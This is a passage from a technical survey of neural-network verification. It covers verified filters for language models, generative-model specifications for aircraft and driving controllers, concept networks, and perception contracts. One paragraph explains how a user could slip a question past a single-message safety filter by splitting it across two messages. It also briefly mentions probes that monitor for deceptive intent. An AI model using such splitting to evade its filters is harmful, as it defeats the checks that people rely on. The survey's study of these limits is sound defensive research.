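Casadio and colleagues would accept much of this. They describe generalisability as a heuristic, and they argue that no embedding function can be perfect because nobody can compute similarity of meaning in general. They therefore think researchers should measure and report embedding error routinely. This is a good reason to publish the figures, since most earlier papers left these assumptions untested. But the claim that a verified region has the right meaning is then a statistical estimate, and it needs a representative sample. Questions written by people who had not seen the dataset, with labels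 agreed by several annotators, would be a much better test.

### A small verified filter in front of a language model

Casadio and colleagues propose using their small verified classifiers as filters because language models are too large to verify. This may change, since *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that verifying individual properties of models with billions of parameters will become feasible.

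A verified filter suits cases in which a missed question is much worse than a false alarm. The filter can't miss a question that falls inside a verified box, but it has no such guarantee outside the boxes. The best R-U-A-Robot classifier caught 94 per cent of the edited questions in a separate test, whereas its verified boxes contained only 21.65 per cent of the variants used to measure coverage. The proof therefore probably doesn't cover most of the questions the filter catches.

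A filter could also pass all of these checks by flagging everything, so a certificate means little without the filter's rate of false alarms. With the larger GPT-based encoder, adversarial training before filtering produced a classifier that came close to flagging everything. It caught 99.8 per cent of the original test questions, but only 60 per cent of the sentences it flagged were questions about being human. If the two classes were equally large in the test set, as they are in the whole dataset, it flagged about two thirds of the ordinary sentences.

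Kezins and colleagues found the same trade-off with their classifiers for toxic text. They lowered the score at which each classifier flags a text until it caught all 100 toxic texts in the test set. The share of their fitted bell curves that lay above the threshold rose from 55 to 100 per cent for BERT and from 90 to 98 per cent for GPT-2. But BERT now flagged 59 of the 100 harmless texts, up from 6, and GPT-2 flagged 83, up from 25. Every box still failed verification at the lower thresholds.

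They also point out that no certificate covers kinds of harm missing from the texts used to build the regions. Their toxic texts contain nothing about weapons or privacy violations, for instance, so even a perfect result would not show that the classifier blocks requests about either.

Another approach is to verify more of the network. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) certifies a toxicity classifier against small changes to the whole sequence of vectors that represents a text. A state space model reads the sequence one vector at a time, multiplying its internal state by a matrix at each step. If that matrix at least halves any disturbance, and each new vector adds a disturbance of at most d, the total disturbance never exceeds d + d/2 + d/4 + … = 2d, however long the text is. The classifier is certified for a toxic text if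 its lowest possible score under these changes is still on the toxic side of the threshold.

This covers sequence processing, which Kezins and colleagues leave out. However, the region is again an ε-ball, so a certificate doesn't show that the classifier would recognise the same request in different words.

Casadio and colleagues suggest that verified classifiers could also check a language model's answers. Some policies for those answers are undecidable, meaning that no program can determine for every possible text whether it complies. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that if a language model can produce any text, a guard that blocks every violation of such a policy must also block infinitely many permitted answers. A fixed limit on answer length removes this obstacle in principle, because only finitely many answers are then possible.

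A filter for questions about whether the user is talking to a human may see only one message at a time, which is a more immediate difficulty. A user could write "i really like too chat to a human" and then send "are you one?" separately. The second message requires disclosure only because of the first, and no region built from single sentences can represent that dependence.

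## Using generative models to describe realistic inputs

When an aircraft turns, a camera on its wing sees the runway from a new angle, and nobody has a formula for converting one picture into the next. A *generative model*, a network that turns a short list of numbers (the *latent vector* z) into an image, can learn the conversion from examples. Toledo and colleagues used one to rule out counterexamples that looked like static. Generative models can also be used to state requirements that would be impractical to write in terms of pixels, such as how a controller should steer when the aircraft is two metres left of the centre line.

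### Joining the generator to the network

Suppose a picture has three pixels and shows one small light. A generator g takes a single number z between 0 and 2, which sets the light's position:

g(z) = (ReLU(1 − z), 1 − ReLU(1 − z) − ReLU(z − 1), ReLU(z − 1)).

At z = 0 the picture is (1, 0, 0), at z = 1 it is (0, 1, 0), and at z = 2 it is (0, 0, 1). For z between these values, two neighbouring pixels share the light. The network under test, f, adds up the pixels and reports a light if the total is at least 0.5.

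A query over pixels would let each pixel range from 0 to 1. This includes the dark picture (0, 0, 0), so the verifier would reject the property. Instead, we can feed the output of g into f and verify the combined network f(g(z)) for every z from 0 to 2. The pixels of g(z) always add to 1, so the property holds. The combined network is an ordinary ReLU network with one input, so existing tools can handle it.

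With a trained generator g, an interval of latent values can represent a turn of the head or a change of lighting. The verifier then proves that the network f gives the required output for every image that g produces from a latent region R. To apply this result to a set A of real images, a developer must also know that g produces every image in A from some z in R, and that the required output is correct for every image g produces from R.

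Regions built from paraphrases must meet the same two conditions. A generator that fails the first can make verification easier. For example, a generator that always drew the light on the left, whatever the value of z, would pass the check above but provide no evidence about lights on the right.

### Keeping an aircraft on the runway

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to a small aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. Its controller receives an 8 × 16-pixel greyscale image and estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. The steering angle is then −0.74p − 0.44θ.

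Katz and colleagues' generator takes p, θ and two latent variables as input. The latent variables account for whatever else affects the picture, such as whether the camera is level with a painted dash or with the gap between two dashes. They trained the generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway. They used a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. The generator was convolutional, which made it unsuitable for most verifiers, so they trained a simpler network, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, to imitate it.

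They divided the possible values of p and θ into a 128 × 128 grid (16,384 cells). For each cell, a verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angles over all states in the cell and all permitted latent values. They then used the equations of motion to compute the range of next states from these angles, and counted every cell that overlapped this range as reachable. The latent values may change arbitrarily between steps, so the analysis includes runs in which painted dashes appear and vanish at random. These runs make the proof harder to obtain but do not invalidate it.

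The proof shows that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error never leaves the runway, provided that the generator can produce every image the camera takes. If the initial heading error is under 10 degrees, the aircraft also reaches a region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) identify two reasons why this method overestimates where the aircraft can go. First, it treats the state and the steering as independent, much as interval arithmetic treats neurons. If the heading error in a cell lies between 0 and 2 degrees and the controller always corrects half of it, the next error lies between 0 and 1, but the method has to allow for anything from −1 to 2. Second, it rounds the result outwards to whole cells after every step.

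Cai and colleagues analyse the equations of motion together with the generator and controller, so that each correction is matched to the heading that produced it. They also join several time steps into one large network, so they round less often. On the taxiing problem, the older method's final set of reachable states was 175 per cent larger than theirs. On an emergency braking system whose images had 24 times as many values as the taxiing images, the older method could not prove any state safe, while the new one made a safety analysis possible.

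Better bounds don't change what the proof is about, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world.

### Images the generator misses

To test their generator, Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find, for each training image, the closest image the generator could produce for the same state. They measured closeness as the Euclidean distance between pixel values, so turning one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1. Their *recall* metric is the share of training images that are within a chosen distance of their closest generated image.

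The test exposed a fault in a generator that Katz and colleagues had made by training the simpler network directly against the discriminator. It seemed to produce only views between the painted dashes, a common failure of GANs called *mode collapse*. A proof based on that generator would not have covered views of the dashes, and the verifier's output would not have revealed the omission. The generator they kept had much smaller distances. In its worst match, the angle of the runway's edge was slightly off.

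Recall is limited as evidence of coverage. Katz and colleagues measured it on the generator's training images, so it doesn't measure how well the generator reproduces new ones. The images all came from one simulator, and the paper leaves other weather and times of day for future work. The generator also produced strange artefacts when the latent variables were near the ends of their range from −1 to 1, so the proof uses only values between −0.8 and 0.8, which discards 36 per cent of the latent square. Recall hardly changed, but the proof no longer covers any image that only the discarded part could produce.

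Wong and Kolter developed a similar test for changes to a given image. In Wong and Kolter (2020), *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, the training data are pairs, such as two photographs of the same scene under different lighting. The generator takes the original photograph x as well as a latent vector, and the set of permitted variations is

S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}.

They require S(x) to contain a close approximation of the second photograph in each pair. Their generator is the decoder half of a *conditional variational autoencoder*. During training, the encoder takes both photographs as input and produces a distribution over latent vectors. The decoder learns to reconstruct the second photograph from the first photograph and a latent vector sampled from that distribution.

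Wong and Kolter proved that good training makes the approximation close, and the central step is an argument about averages. Suppose the proposals for a pair have an average squared error of 0.02, and 90 per cent of them lie within the permitted radius. Then at least one proposal within the radius has a squared error of at most 0.02/0.9, or about 0.022, because if they all had larger errors, the average would exceed 0.02. The rest of the proof shows how large the radius has to be.

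The bound applies to pairs for which the training error is known. Checking the bound for a new scene requires taking the second photograph, although Wong and Kolter's measures can also be computed on test pairs. In their lighting experiment, the closest image in S(x) had an average error of 0.006, compared with 0.049 for a random image from the set, so the set does adapt to the real change in lighting. But an error above zero means the real photograph lies outside S(x), so even a complete proof about S(x) would not strictly cover it.

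A developer could close this small gap by adding noise to the generator's output. If every image in A is within distance r of a generated image, it is enough to verify f(g(z) + d) for every z in R and every d with ‖d‖ ≤ r. Katz and colleagues mention combining their method with noise as future work. For the taxiing problem, adding noise would raise the number of inputs from 4 to 132, losing much of the benefit of using a generator. The developer would still need a value of r that holds for images nobody has collected.

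### Turning a head

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, wanted to know whether a network's description of a face changes as the head turns. They flipped a photograph left to right and encoded both versions as latent vectors e₁ and e₂. They then considered every point on the straight line between them:

e₁ + α(e₂ − e₁), for α from 0 to 1.

Decoding the points in order gives a series of pictures in which the head turns from one side to the other, although the developers never photographed the angles in between.

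The straight line in latent space maps to a curve of pictures in pixel space. The three-pixel light, for instance, moves from (1, 0, 0) through (0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 1). Any convex region that contains both ends of this curve also contains their average, (0.5, 0, 0.5), which shows two dim lights. For the face, the average is a nonsensical overlay of two heads. Verifiers that enclose the pictures in a convex shape have to include this overlay, and the two zonotope methods that Mirman and colleagues tried on similar networks for handwritten digits could not prove anything.

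Their own verifier, ApproxLine, follows the curve. A ReLU layer turns a straight segment into a chain of straight segments that can bend wherever a neuron switches on or off. Tracking every segment uses too much memory in a large network, so ApproxLine replaces groups of short neighbouring segments with boxes. It also records how much of the original line each piece represents. In a worked example, one box represents 60 per cent of the line and one segment the remaining 40. If every point in the box gets the right label, at least 60 per cent of the line is guaranteed to get it too, whereas sampling would give only an estimate.

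The decoder had 74,128 neurons, and the network under test detected 40 facial attributes, such as baldness. Mirman and colleagues proved that 32 of the 40 stayed the same throughout the turn. In another experiment they moved the latent vector in the direction associated with moustaches, and 30 attributes stayed the same. The attribute "no beard" kept its value for between 83.522 and 83.528 per cent of the line.

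This narrow range describes points on one line through latent space, not 83.5 per cent of real people with moustaches. The result also doesn't show which network is at fault, since the decoder may have drawn some beard along with the moustache, or the detector may have confused the two. Mirman and colleagues accept this. Their method can check either network if the other is trustworthy. If neither is, it can only check whether the two agree. *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021) presents a later version of the verifier, called GenProve.

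### Giving a latent direction the right meaning

Labelling a direction in latent space "head angle" does not guarantee that it represents head angle. In *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, Yuan, Wang and Su (2023) ask for two properties. *Independence* means that moving in one direction causes only the intended change, and *continuity* means that the image changes gradually. To encourage continuity, they add a term to the generator's training loss. At each training step they pick two latent vectors and a point part of the way between them, say 30 per cent. The loss increases if the image at that point is not about 30 per cent of the way along the shortest path between the two end images. Independence is still needed, because a direction could smoothly turn a head and darken the room at the same time.

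Labels can help separate the changes. In *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023) train one latent dimension per attribute, so that, for example, 0 means no glasses and 1 means glasses. To test the separation, they divide the largest response among the wrong dimensions by the response of the right one. Without labels, the dimensions responded about equally, and training with labels lowered this ratio. The test still depends on the encoder and covers only labelled attributes.

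In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) attach a driving instruction to each latent region. Their tool, SEVIN, encodes 80 × 64 pixel images from a driving simulator as eight-number vectors. It groups the vectors by steering action and draws a convex hull around samples from each group. α,β-CROWN then checks the decoder and the controller together. One property it checks is that the controller does not steer right for any latent vector in the "left" region.

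They tested two controllers on five such properties, and both passed them all on normal images. They then retrained the autoencoder on images with altered brightness or motion blur and built new regions. In these tests, 45 of 50 checks succeeded. The larger controller, based on ResNet18, failed only when brightness varied by up to 50 per cent. Nearly all the proofs took less than a second, and they were about 7 to 11 times faster than comparable checks on pixels.

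Parameshwaran and Wang assume that the controller steers almost the same way for an image and its reconstruction, and they aim for a difference of about 1 per cent. Comparing steering is a more relevant test than measuring pixel distance, because a tiny change in an image can affect the controller much more than a large one. But the test can only be run on images that someone has collected.

The proof also requires the region's steering action to be correct for every point in the region. Parameshwaran and Wang present this as a lemma, arguing that each point is a weighted average of correctly labelled points. That doesn't follow, because the decoder isn't linear. Pictures of right bends could lie between bright and dark pictures of left bends, just as an unrelated sentence can lie between two questions about being human. In that case, a successful proof would guarantee that the car steers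 the wrong way on those right bends.

The groups are also defined inconsistently. The text describes the labels as actions recorded from the simulator's autopilot, but the formula for each group selects images by the controller's own output. If the formula is the correct description, an image of a right bend on which the controller wrongly steers left would go into the "left" group, and the proof would treat steering left there as correct.

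### Leaving the decoder out of the proof

A more realistic decoder is usually a larger one, which makes verification harder. Hanspal and Lomuscio measured this with a small network that classifies faces as male or female. For each set-up, they ran 100 queries to check whether the network's classification stays the same along a line in latent space between a photograph and its mirror image.

| Networks in the proof | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided | Average time per proof |
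|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder and whole classifier | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 s |
| Deeper decoder and whole classifier | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 s |
| ResNet18 decoder and whole classifier | 0 | 42 | 58 | none proved |
| Inverted encoder layer and last part of classifier | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 s |
| The same, with more of the classifier | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 s |

The ResNet18 decoder produced the most realistic images and allowed no proofs at all.

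The last two rows show Hanspal and Lomuscio's alternative. They split the classifier into early layers, which turn an image into a list of features, and later layers, which turn the features into an answer. After the early layers, they add an encoder layer that has an exact inverse. The inverse converts a latent region directly into features, so the verifier needs only the inverse and the later layers. The decoder still helps with training and with turning counterexamples into pictures, but its flaws no longer affect the proof.

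The proof now applies to any real image whose encoding falls in the region, much like the proofs for sentence classifiers. However, a line has no width, so hardly any real image will have an encoding exactly on it. Hanspal and Lomuscio produced images of objects at intermediate poses and measured how far their encodings were from the line. Most were much closer than with an untrained encoder, but the guarantee does not cover encodings off the line. They also tried to verify boxes around an encoding, which do have width. With each latent number allowed to change by at most 0.01, they succeeded on fewer than 10 per cent of queries.

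The high success rates on lines are also less impressive than they look. If everything in the proof were linear, two endpoints with the same label would guarantee that label for every point between them, however badly the classifier handled real intermediate poses. The set-up with 99 proofs is close to this case because it contains only one layer of activation functions. Hanspal and Lomuscio also acknowledge that the specification depends partly on the network under test. They argue that the network's early layers can be treated as part of an independent encoder, but if those layers discard the difference between two poses, verifying the later layers cannot reveal the problem.

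On faces, only 34 per cent of the counterexamples still fooled the complete classifier after decoding, and the rest were spurious. A short search near each spurious counterexample found a genuine one in every case. On traffic signs, the search raised the share of genuine counterexamples from 85 to 92 per cent. Even spurious counterexamples were therefore good places to start looking for real faults.

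### Generating interference instead of images

A generator can also represent an attacker. Le and colleagues, whose verified chain of networks transmits a compressed image by radio, use one to turn a random list of numbers, the trigger, into noise that an attacker might add to the signal. They keep this generator separate from the other networks. They use an optimisation program to calculate lower and upper bounds on each coordinate of the noise, given a limit on the attacker's power, and verify the chain for all noise within those bounds.

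The resulting box contains noise that the generator cannot produce, so when the verifier finds a counterexample, Le and colleagues search for a trigger that causes the same kind of error. They proved 263 of 600 properties and found violations of 291 with α,β-CROWN.

The guarantee covers the noise from one trained attacker and any other noise inside the box. A different trained generator might produce noise outside it. The power limit already restricts each coordinate, so Le and colleagues could have verified the whole permitted range and covered every attacker within the limit, though fewer proofs would probably have succeeded. They also split the trigger's range from −1 to 1 into ten intervals and test each separately. Their notation suggests that all the trigger's coordinates lie in the same interval. For a trigger of 16 random numbers, the chance of that is about 1 in 10¹⁵, so the intervals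 would leave out nearly all possible triggers.

Le and colleagues' results show that the system is easier to verify when it compresses images more heavily, but not that it is harder to attack. They proved 150 of 300 properties with 16 transmitted numbers and only one with 64, and they conclude that heavier compression makes the system more secure. But a standard attack succeeded slightly more often with 16 numbers (106 times) than with 64 (91 times). The main difference was in the undecided cases, which rose from 45 with 16 numbers to 205 with 64.

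### Carrying a specification through the encoder

The methods above all leave some doubt about whether a latent region matches the requirement. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, try to remove this doubt by starting from explicitly defined regions and calculating where the encoder maps them. Their requirements have the form "reach the goal and avoid the obstacles on the way".

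Suppose a robot's position is (x, y) and the encoder keeps only x. An obstacle that occupies x from 2 to 3 and y from 0 to 1 becomes the interval from 2 to 3. The method has to treat this interval as unsafe, even though the robot could pass the obstacle at y = 4. A latent point counts as part of the goal, by contrast, only if every state that the encoder maps to it is in the goal. These rules can cause the method to reject a safe robot, but not to accept an unsafe one.

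To find the encoded shape of an obstacle, Reed and colleagues sample states inside it, encode them, draw a convex hull around the results and expand the hull by a calculated margin. The expanded hull contains the whole encoded obstacle with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is 10⁻⁵. Casadio and colleagues had no such margin for their boxes around paraphrases. A program can sample randomly from the whole of an obstacle because its boundaries are exact, but nobody can sample this way from all the sentences with a given meaning.

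Several states may share a latent point and then move to different places, so one latent point can have many successors. Reed and colleagues bound the set of successors with Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that predicts a function from examples with a margin of error. They divide the latent space into cells and, for each one, record every cell the system might enter next. They prove, without using the decoder, that if all paths from a cell reach the goal safely, then every original state encoded in that cell does too, with the stated confidence.

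Reed and colleagues' largest example is a simulated robot with 24 distance sensors and a neural controller. They reduced its 26 numbers to a two-dimensional latent space and verified about 48 per cent of that space. Building the grid of cells and transitions took about an hour and three quarters. Some of the remaining cells contain both safe and unsafe starting states, so no method that works only with whole cells could verify them.

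The confidence level covers the sampling of regions but not the method's other assumptions, which are that the system has no random noise, that its behaviour is smooth in a precise sense, and that there is enough data to learn an accurate model of it. The encoder must also be a convex function, which limits what it can represent.

The robot's sensor readings are easier to handle than camera images because the robot's position and the obstacles completely determine them. With a camera, the state would also have to include the weather, the lighting and the appearance of other vehicles, and someone would have to define which combinations are realistic before a program could sample from them.

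## Specifying through learned concepts and bounds on perception error

The rule that a car must slow down for a stop sign can't be written in terms of pixels. One workaround is to use a second network to classify whether an image shows a stop sign, and to refer to its output in the specification. Another is to leave images out of the specification and determine how large the errors in the car's estimates of its surroundings can be before the car becomes unsafe.

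### A second network inside the specification

Suppose f takes an image from the front camera and outputs a driving command, and g outputs "yes" if the image contains a stop sign. Xie and colleagues call g a *specification network* and write the requirement as

for every image x, if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

They call this *neuro-symbolic verification*, because the specification combines logic with a neural network. The verifier encodes both networks as constraints on the same x and searches for an image where g outputs "yes" and f does not output "decelerate". Marabou didn't accept queries with several networks, so Xie and colleagues extended it.

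A specification network can also restrict a proof to realistic images. An autoencoder compresses an image x and then reconstructs it. One trained on handwritten digits usually reconstructs digits well and other images badly. The condition "the reconstruction differs from x by at most ε in every pixel" can therefore stand in for "x looks like a digit".

Xie and colleagues ran 2,200 queries on small networks for handwritten digits and traffic signs. Some queries required f to recognise every image that g recognised. Others required f to be confident about any image that an autoencoder reconstructed well, or required two networks to give nearly the same outputs. On digits, one query timed out and all the others produced counterexamples. On traffic signs, the verifier proved every recognition property and refuted all the rest. The autoencoder made the counterexamples more useful, since those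 found without it looked like random noise and the published examples found with it resemble digits.

The traffic-sign proofs are surprising because they cover every possible 256-pixel image, including noise. Xie and colleagues think the proofs succeeded because of the low resolution. But the property would also hold for any f if the specification network never output "yes", and the reported results don't rule this out. Xie and colleagues describe the confidence property as requiring a correct and confident answer, but its formula has no term for the correct answer, so a confidently wrong network would satisfy it.

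### Which errors of the concept network matter

The proof covers images for which g outputs "yes", while the driver cares about images with a stop sign. These sets can differ because g can output "yes" when there is no stop sign, or fail to output "yes" when there is one.

| | Image has a stop sign | Image has no stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| g outputs "yes" | The car is guaranteed to brake | The car is guaranteed to brake needlessly |
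| g outputs "no" | No guarantee | No requirement |

A missed sign invalidates the conclusion that the car always brakes for stop signs. A false alarm leaves that conclusion intact but makes the proof harder to obtain, because the verifier will reject a network that correctly drives on.

The errors have the opposite effect when the concept is in the conclusion, as in "if f reports a stop sign, then g(x) = 'yes'". Here a false alarm by g can hide a false report by f, but if g misses a sign, that only makes the proof harder.

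Two networks trained on the same data are likely to miss the same signs. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training g on different data, preferably with a different architecture. They also suggest that regulators or testing bodies, such as Germany's TÜV, could supply specification networks.

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020) say the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an image has the concept but the concept network misses it. This figure can be misleading for rare concepts. If 1 per cent of images contain a stop sign, a network that misses a fifth of the signs has a γ of 0.2 per cent, which gives a guarantee of 99.8 per cent. A network that always outputs "no" has a γ of 1 per cent, so its guarantee would be 99 per cent, although the proof would cover no signs. The share of signs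 that the network misses, 20 per cent in the first case and 100 per cent in the second, is more informative.

### Properties over hidden layers

Cheng and colleagues studied a network developed by Audi that takes camera images and outputs the next point a car should drive to. They wanted to prove that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. Such networks can have millions of neurons, too many for the verifiers they had.

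They therefore attached a small classifier, h, to one of the network's last layers. People label images according to whether the road bends right, and h learns to predict the label from the neuron values in that layer. The verifier then needs only h and the network layers after that one. It searches for neuron values for which h outputs "bends right" and the later layers output "far left". If there are none, no image can cause this combination, whatever the earlier layers do.

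If the neurons could take any values, the verifier would probably find a spurious counterexample. Cheng and colleagues therefore recorded the smallest and largest value of each neuron over the training images and searched only within those limits. Sometimes they also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons, because separate limits were too loose. A new image may still produce values outside the limits, so the car has to check for this while driving and raise a warning if it happens.

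This was enough to prove that the network never steers far left on a right bend. They couldn't prove that it never suggests driving straight ahead there, and they suspect that the network itself is at fault. For some other concepts, such as traffic in the adjacent lanes, h did little better than chance. The last layers tend to keep only the information the network needs for its output. This is a problem for verification, because a concept that the network wrongly ignores may be the one a developer most wants to test.

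The proof also assumes that h is right about every image, on the grounds that it is right about every training image. But a network can get every training image right by memorising the training data, which here came from one stretch of a German motorway. The check on neuron values doesn't test this assumption, because an unusual right bend could keep every neuron within its limits while h outputs "no".

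### Reading concepts through a vision-language model

Cheng and colleagues needed labelled images for each concept. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues replaced the labels with captions in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024). They used CLIP, a model with one encoder for images and another for text, trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. To represent a concept such as "metallic", they averaged the vectors of several captions, like "a photo of a metallic object". They measured a concept's strength in an image by the cosine similarity between this average and the image's vector.

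Their specifications compare two strengths. For example,

if f(x) = truck, then wheels > ears

requires "wheels" to be stronger than "ears" in every image that f labels as a truck.

Analysing CLIP's image encoder would take too much computation, so Mangal and colleagues learned a map of the form Mz + d, which converts a vector z from f's last hidden layer into an approximation of CLIP's vector for the same image. The verifier then has to analyse only this map and f's last layer. Cosine similarity normally isn't linear, but both sides of the comparison divide by the length of the same image vector, so that length cancels out and leaves a set of linear inequalities. For the image classifier they tested, a ResNet18 whose last layer has about 5,000 parameters, a solver took at most a few seconds per query.

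Suppose the converted vectors had only two coordinates, with "wheels" pointing along the first and "ears" along the second. Then "wheels > ears" means the first coordinate is larger. A box from 0.4 to 0.9 in the first coordinate and from 0.1 to 0.5 in the second contains the point (0.4, 0.5), where "ears" is stronger. The specification holds in this box only if f gives every such point a label other than "truck".

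Mangal and colleagues drew such boxes around the vectors of real images, first for a whole class and then for smaller groups. Violations were smaller in the tighter boxes. Of the 21 small boxes for trucks and cars, three satisfied every specification, but each of the three contained only one point. They conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, and they attribute many of the violations to noise in the boxes. They suggest checking the specifications on each image while the system runs. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) also deals with runtime use.

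They also say that a proof is only as reliable as the concept measurements behind it. On test images, the map accounted for about 79 per cent of the variation in CLIP's vectors. In one case, ResNet18 mistook a plane for a ship. CLIP recognised the plane in the photograph, but classified ResNet18's vector as "ship" after the map had converted it.

The map had reproduced the network's mistake in the concepts. A proof of "wheels > ears" therefore shows that the label "truck" agrees with the network's internal features, not that the photograph shows wheels. Such a proof can help a developer check whether the network chooses a label for sensible reasons, which is how Mangal and colleagues present it, but it is not independent evidence that the label is right.

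### Concepts in language-model activations

Small classifiers like h also exist for language models, where researchers call them *probes*. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes were first used to find out what information a model's internal state contains. Researchers have since turned them into safety monitors that look for signs of deceptive intent or high-stakes conversations. These monitors have no formal guarantees. *RepV* (2025) looks for safety signals in a model's activations to check plans against rules written in ordinary language, which are too ambiguous for conventional formal methods.

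The work of Kezins and colleagues on toxic text comes closest to a formal property, but their proofs cover only a classifier's final step. In principle, a probe could also serve as a premise, as in "if the probe detects a request for a weapon, the model refuses". To prove this, a verifier would have to analyse every layer after the probe and the token-by-token generation of a whole answer, which is far beyond current tools.

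Shakya, Thapa Magar and colleagues (2023), in *On the Verification of Embeddings with Hybrid Markov Logic*, check the embeddings themselves. One of their example rules is that two friends with nearby embeddings either both have flu or both don't. They bound the probability of such a rule under a trusted embedding and under a new one, then compare the bounds. A successful check shows that the two embeddings support the rule to a similar degree, but not that every pair of people satisfies it.

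### How much error a controller can tolerate

Many control systems use perception only to estimate a few quantities, such as a car's distance from the centre line. A *perception contract* specifies which estimates are acceptable for each true value. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) defines an estimate as acceptable if the controller preserves an *invariant* when it acts on that estimate. The invariant is a condition that guarantees safety and, with perfect perception, remains true after every step.

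Suppose a car is d metres to the right of the centre line, and the edge of the lane is 2 metres from the line. The controller receives an estimate d̂ and moves the car half that distance back towards the line, so the next position is d − 0.5d̂. The invariant is that the car never gets further from the line than it was before, which requires

|d − 0.5d̂| ≤ |d|.

At d = 1, this holds for every estimate from 0 to 4 metres, so the estimate can be 1 metre too low or 3 metres too high. A higher estimate would send the car more than 1 metre past the line.

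At d = 0, however, the only acceptable estimate is exactly 0, and no camera is that accurate. Astorga and colleagues had the same problem near the centre of the lane and relaxed their invariant there. If the car may move freely within 0.2 metres of the line, the requirement becomes

|d − 0.5d̂| ≤ max(|d|, 0.2).

Estimates from −0.4 to 0.4 are now acceptable at d = 0. Solving the inequality for other values of d shows that an error of up to 0.2 metres is acceptable everywhere. A car that starts within 1.2 metres of the line therefore stays within 1.2 metres, provided every estimate meets the contract.

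Of the three lemmas that link a network to a whole system, this argument is the one that derives the system property from the solution property, and it doesn't mention images. The remaining step is to show that perception meets the contract for every image the camera could take. Astorga and colleagues say nobody can prove this, because there is no formal description of which images correspond to which positions.

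A developer can make a proof possible by replacing the real camera with a mathematical model or an image generator, but the proof then depends on how accurate the substitute is. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier analysis of automated landing that modeled the camera using the geometry of perspective. The analysis gave strong guarantees, but building the model took expertise and the result was tailored to one application.

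### Learning a contract from images

For a real car, the equations of motion contain trigonometric functions, and the full set of acceptable estimates may have no simple formula. Astorga and colleagues' tool therefore learns a simpler contract from examples, each of which pairs a true position and heading with the estimates that perception produced from an image. The tool proposes a decision tree that accepts all the acceptable examples. The solver Gurobi then searches for estimates that the tree accepts but that break the invariant. If it finds any, the tool adds them as examples to reject and proposes a new tree.

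They tested this on a simulated electric car that detects lanes with the LaneNet network. They used 24,144 images and divided the car's positions and headings into 40 regions. For speeds between 2.5 and 3 metres per second, the tool found a contract for every region. One contract applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 metres to the left of the line and turned slightly towards it. If the errors in distance (in metres) and heading (in radians) add up to less than 0.163, the heading error must be below 0.132 radians, or about 7.6 degrees. A different rule applies to larger combined errors.

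LaneNet may not meet the contract found for a region. In ten of the 40 regions, some of the training images led to unacceptable estimates, which the contracts leave out. When the car was at the edge of the road and facing outwards, LaneNet often failed and the controller drove the car off the road.

The proof that the contracts preserve the invariant isn't complete either. Gurobi approximates the trigonometric functions and sometimes returned false counterexamples. When all the counterexamples it returned were false, Astorga and colleagues accepted the contract, though they acknowledge that they had not technically proved it safe.

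To test the contracts on new images, they simulated 800 drives. In the regions where all the training images had been acceptable, the contracts classified about 99.9 per cent of the new estimates correctly. This shows that the contracts separate safe estimates from dangerous ones well, but it doesn't measure how often LaneNet met them, because a dangerous estimate that a contract rejects also counts as correctly classified.

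The contracts build on Hsieh, Li and colleagues' *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (2022), which describes acceptable errors with simpler shapes. In the comparison by Astorga and colleagues, the older method took about 5 seconds per region, compared with more than 90 for the new one. But in the regions with some unacceptable estimates, the older method included only 51 per cent of the acceptable ones on average, while the new contracts included all of them.

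### Testing whether perception meets the contract

Li and colleagues measure *conformance*, the percentage of estimates that meet the contract. If n independent samples have a conformance of p̂, Hoeffding's inequality states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true conformance is at least

p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

For a margin of one percentage point and 99.9 per cent confidence, n must be at least ln(1000)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 34,500.

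They applied this to a simulated aircraft that estimates its position from camera images of the runway, starting 2.3 kilometres from touchdown. Their algorithm varies the brightness and the angle of the sun, and removes lighting conditions until it can prove that every estimate allowed by the contract keeps the aircraft on a safe approach. They measured a conformance of 92.4 per cent on about 40,000 samples from the remaining conditions. The formula gives a lower bound of about 91.5 per cent for the true figure.

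The proof applies to a landing only if every estimate made during it meets the contract, whereas the measurement is about single images. Together, they therefore don't show that 91.5 per cent of landings are safe. In 30 further simulated landings, 29,590 of roughly 30,000 estimates met the contract. That is an average of about 14 violations per landing, so the proof doesn't apply to a typical landing.

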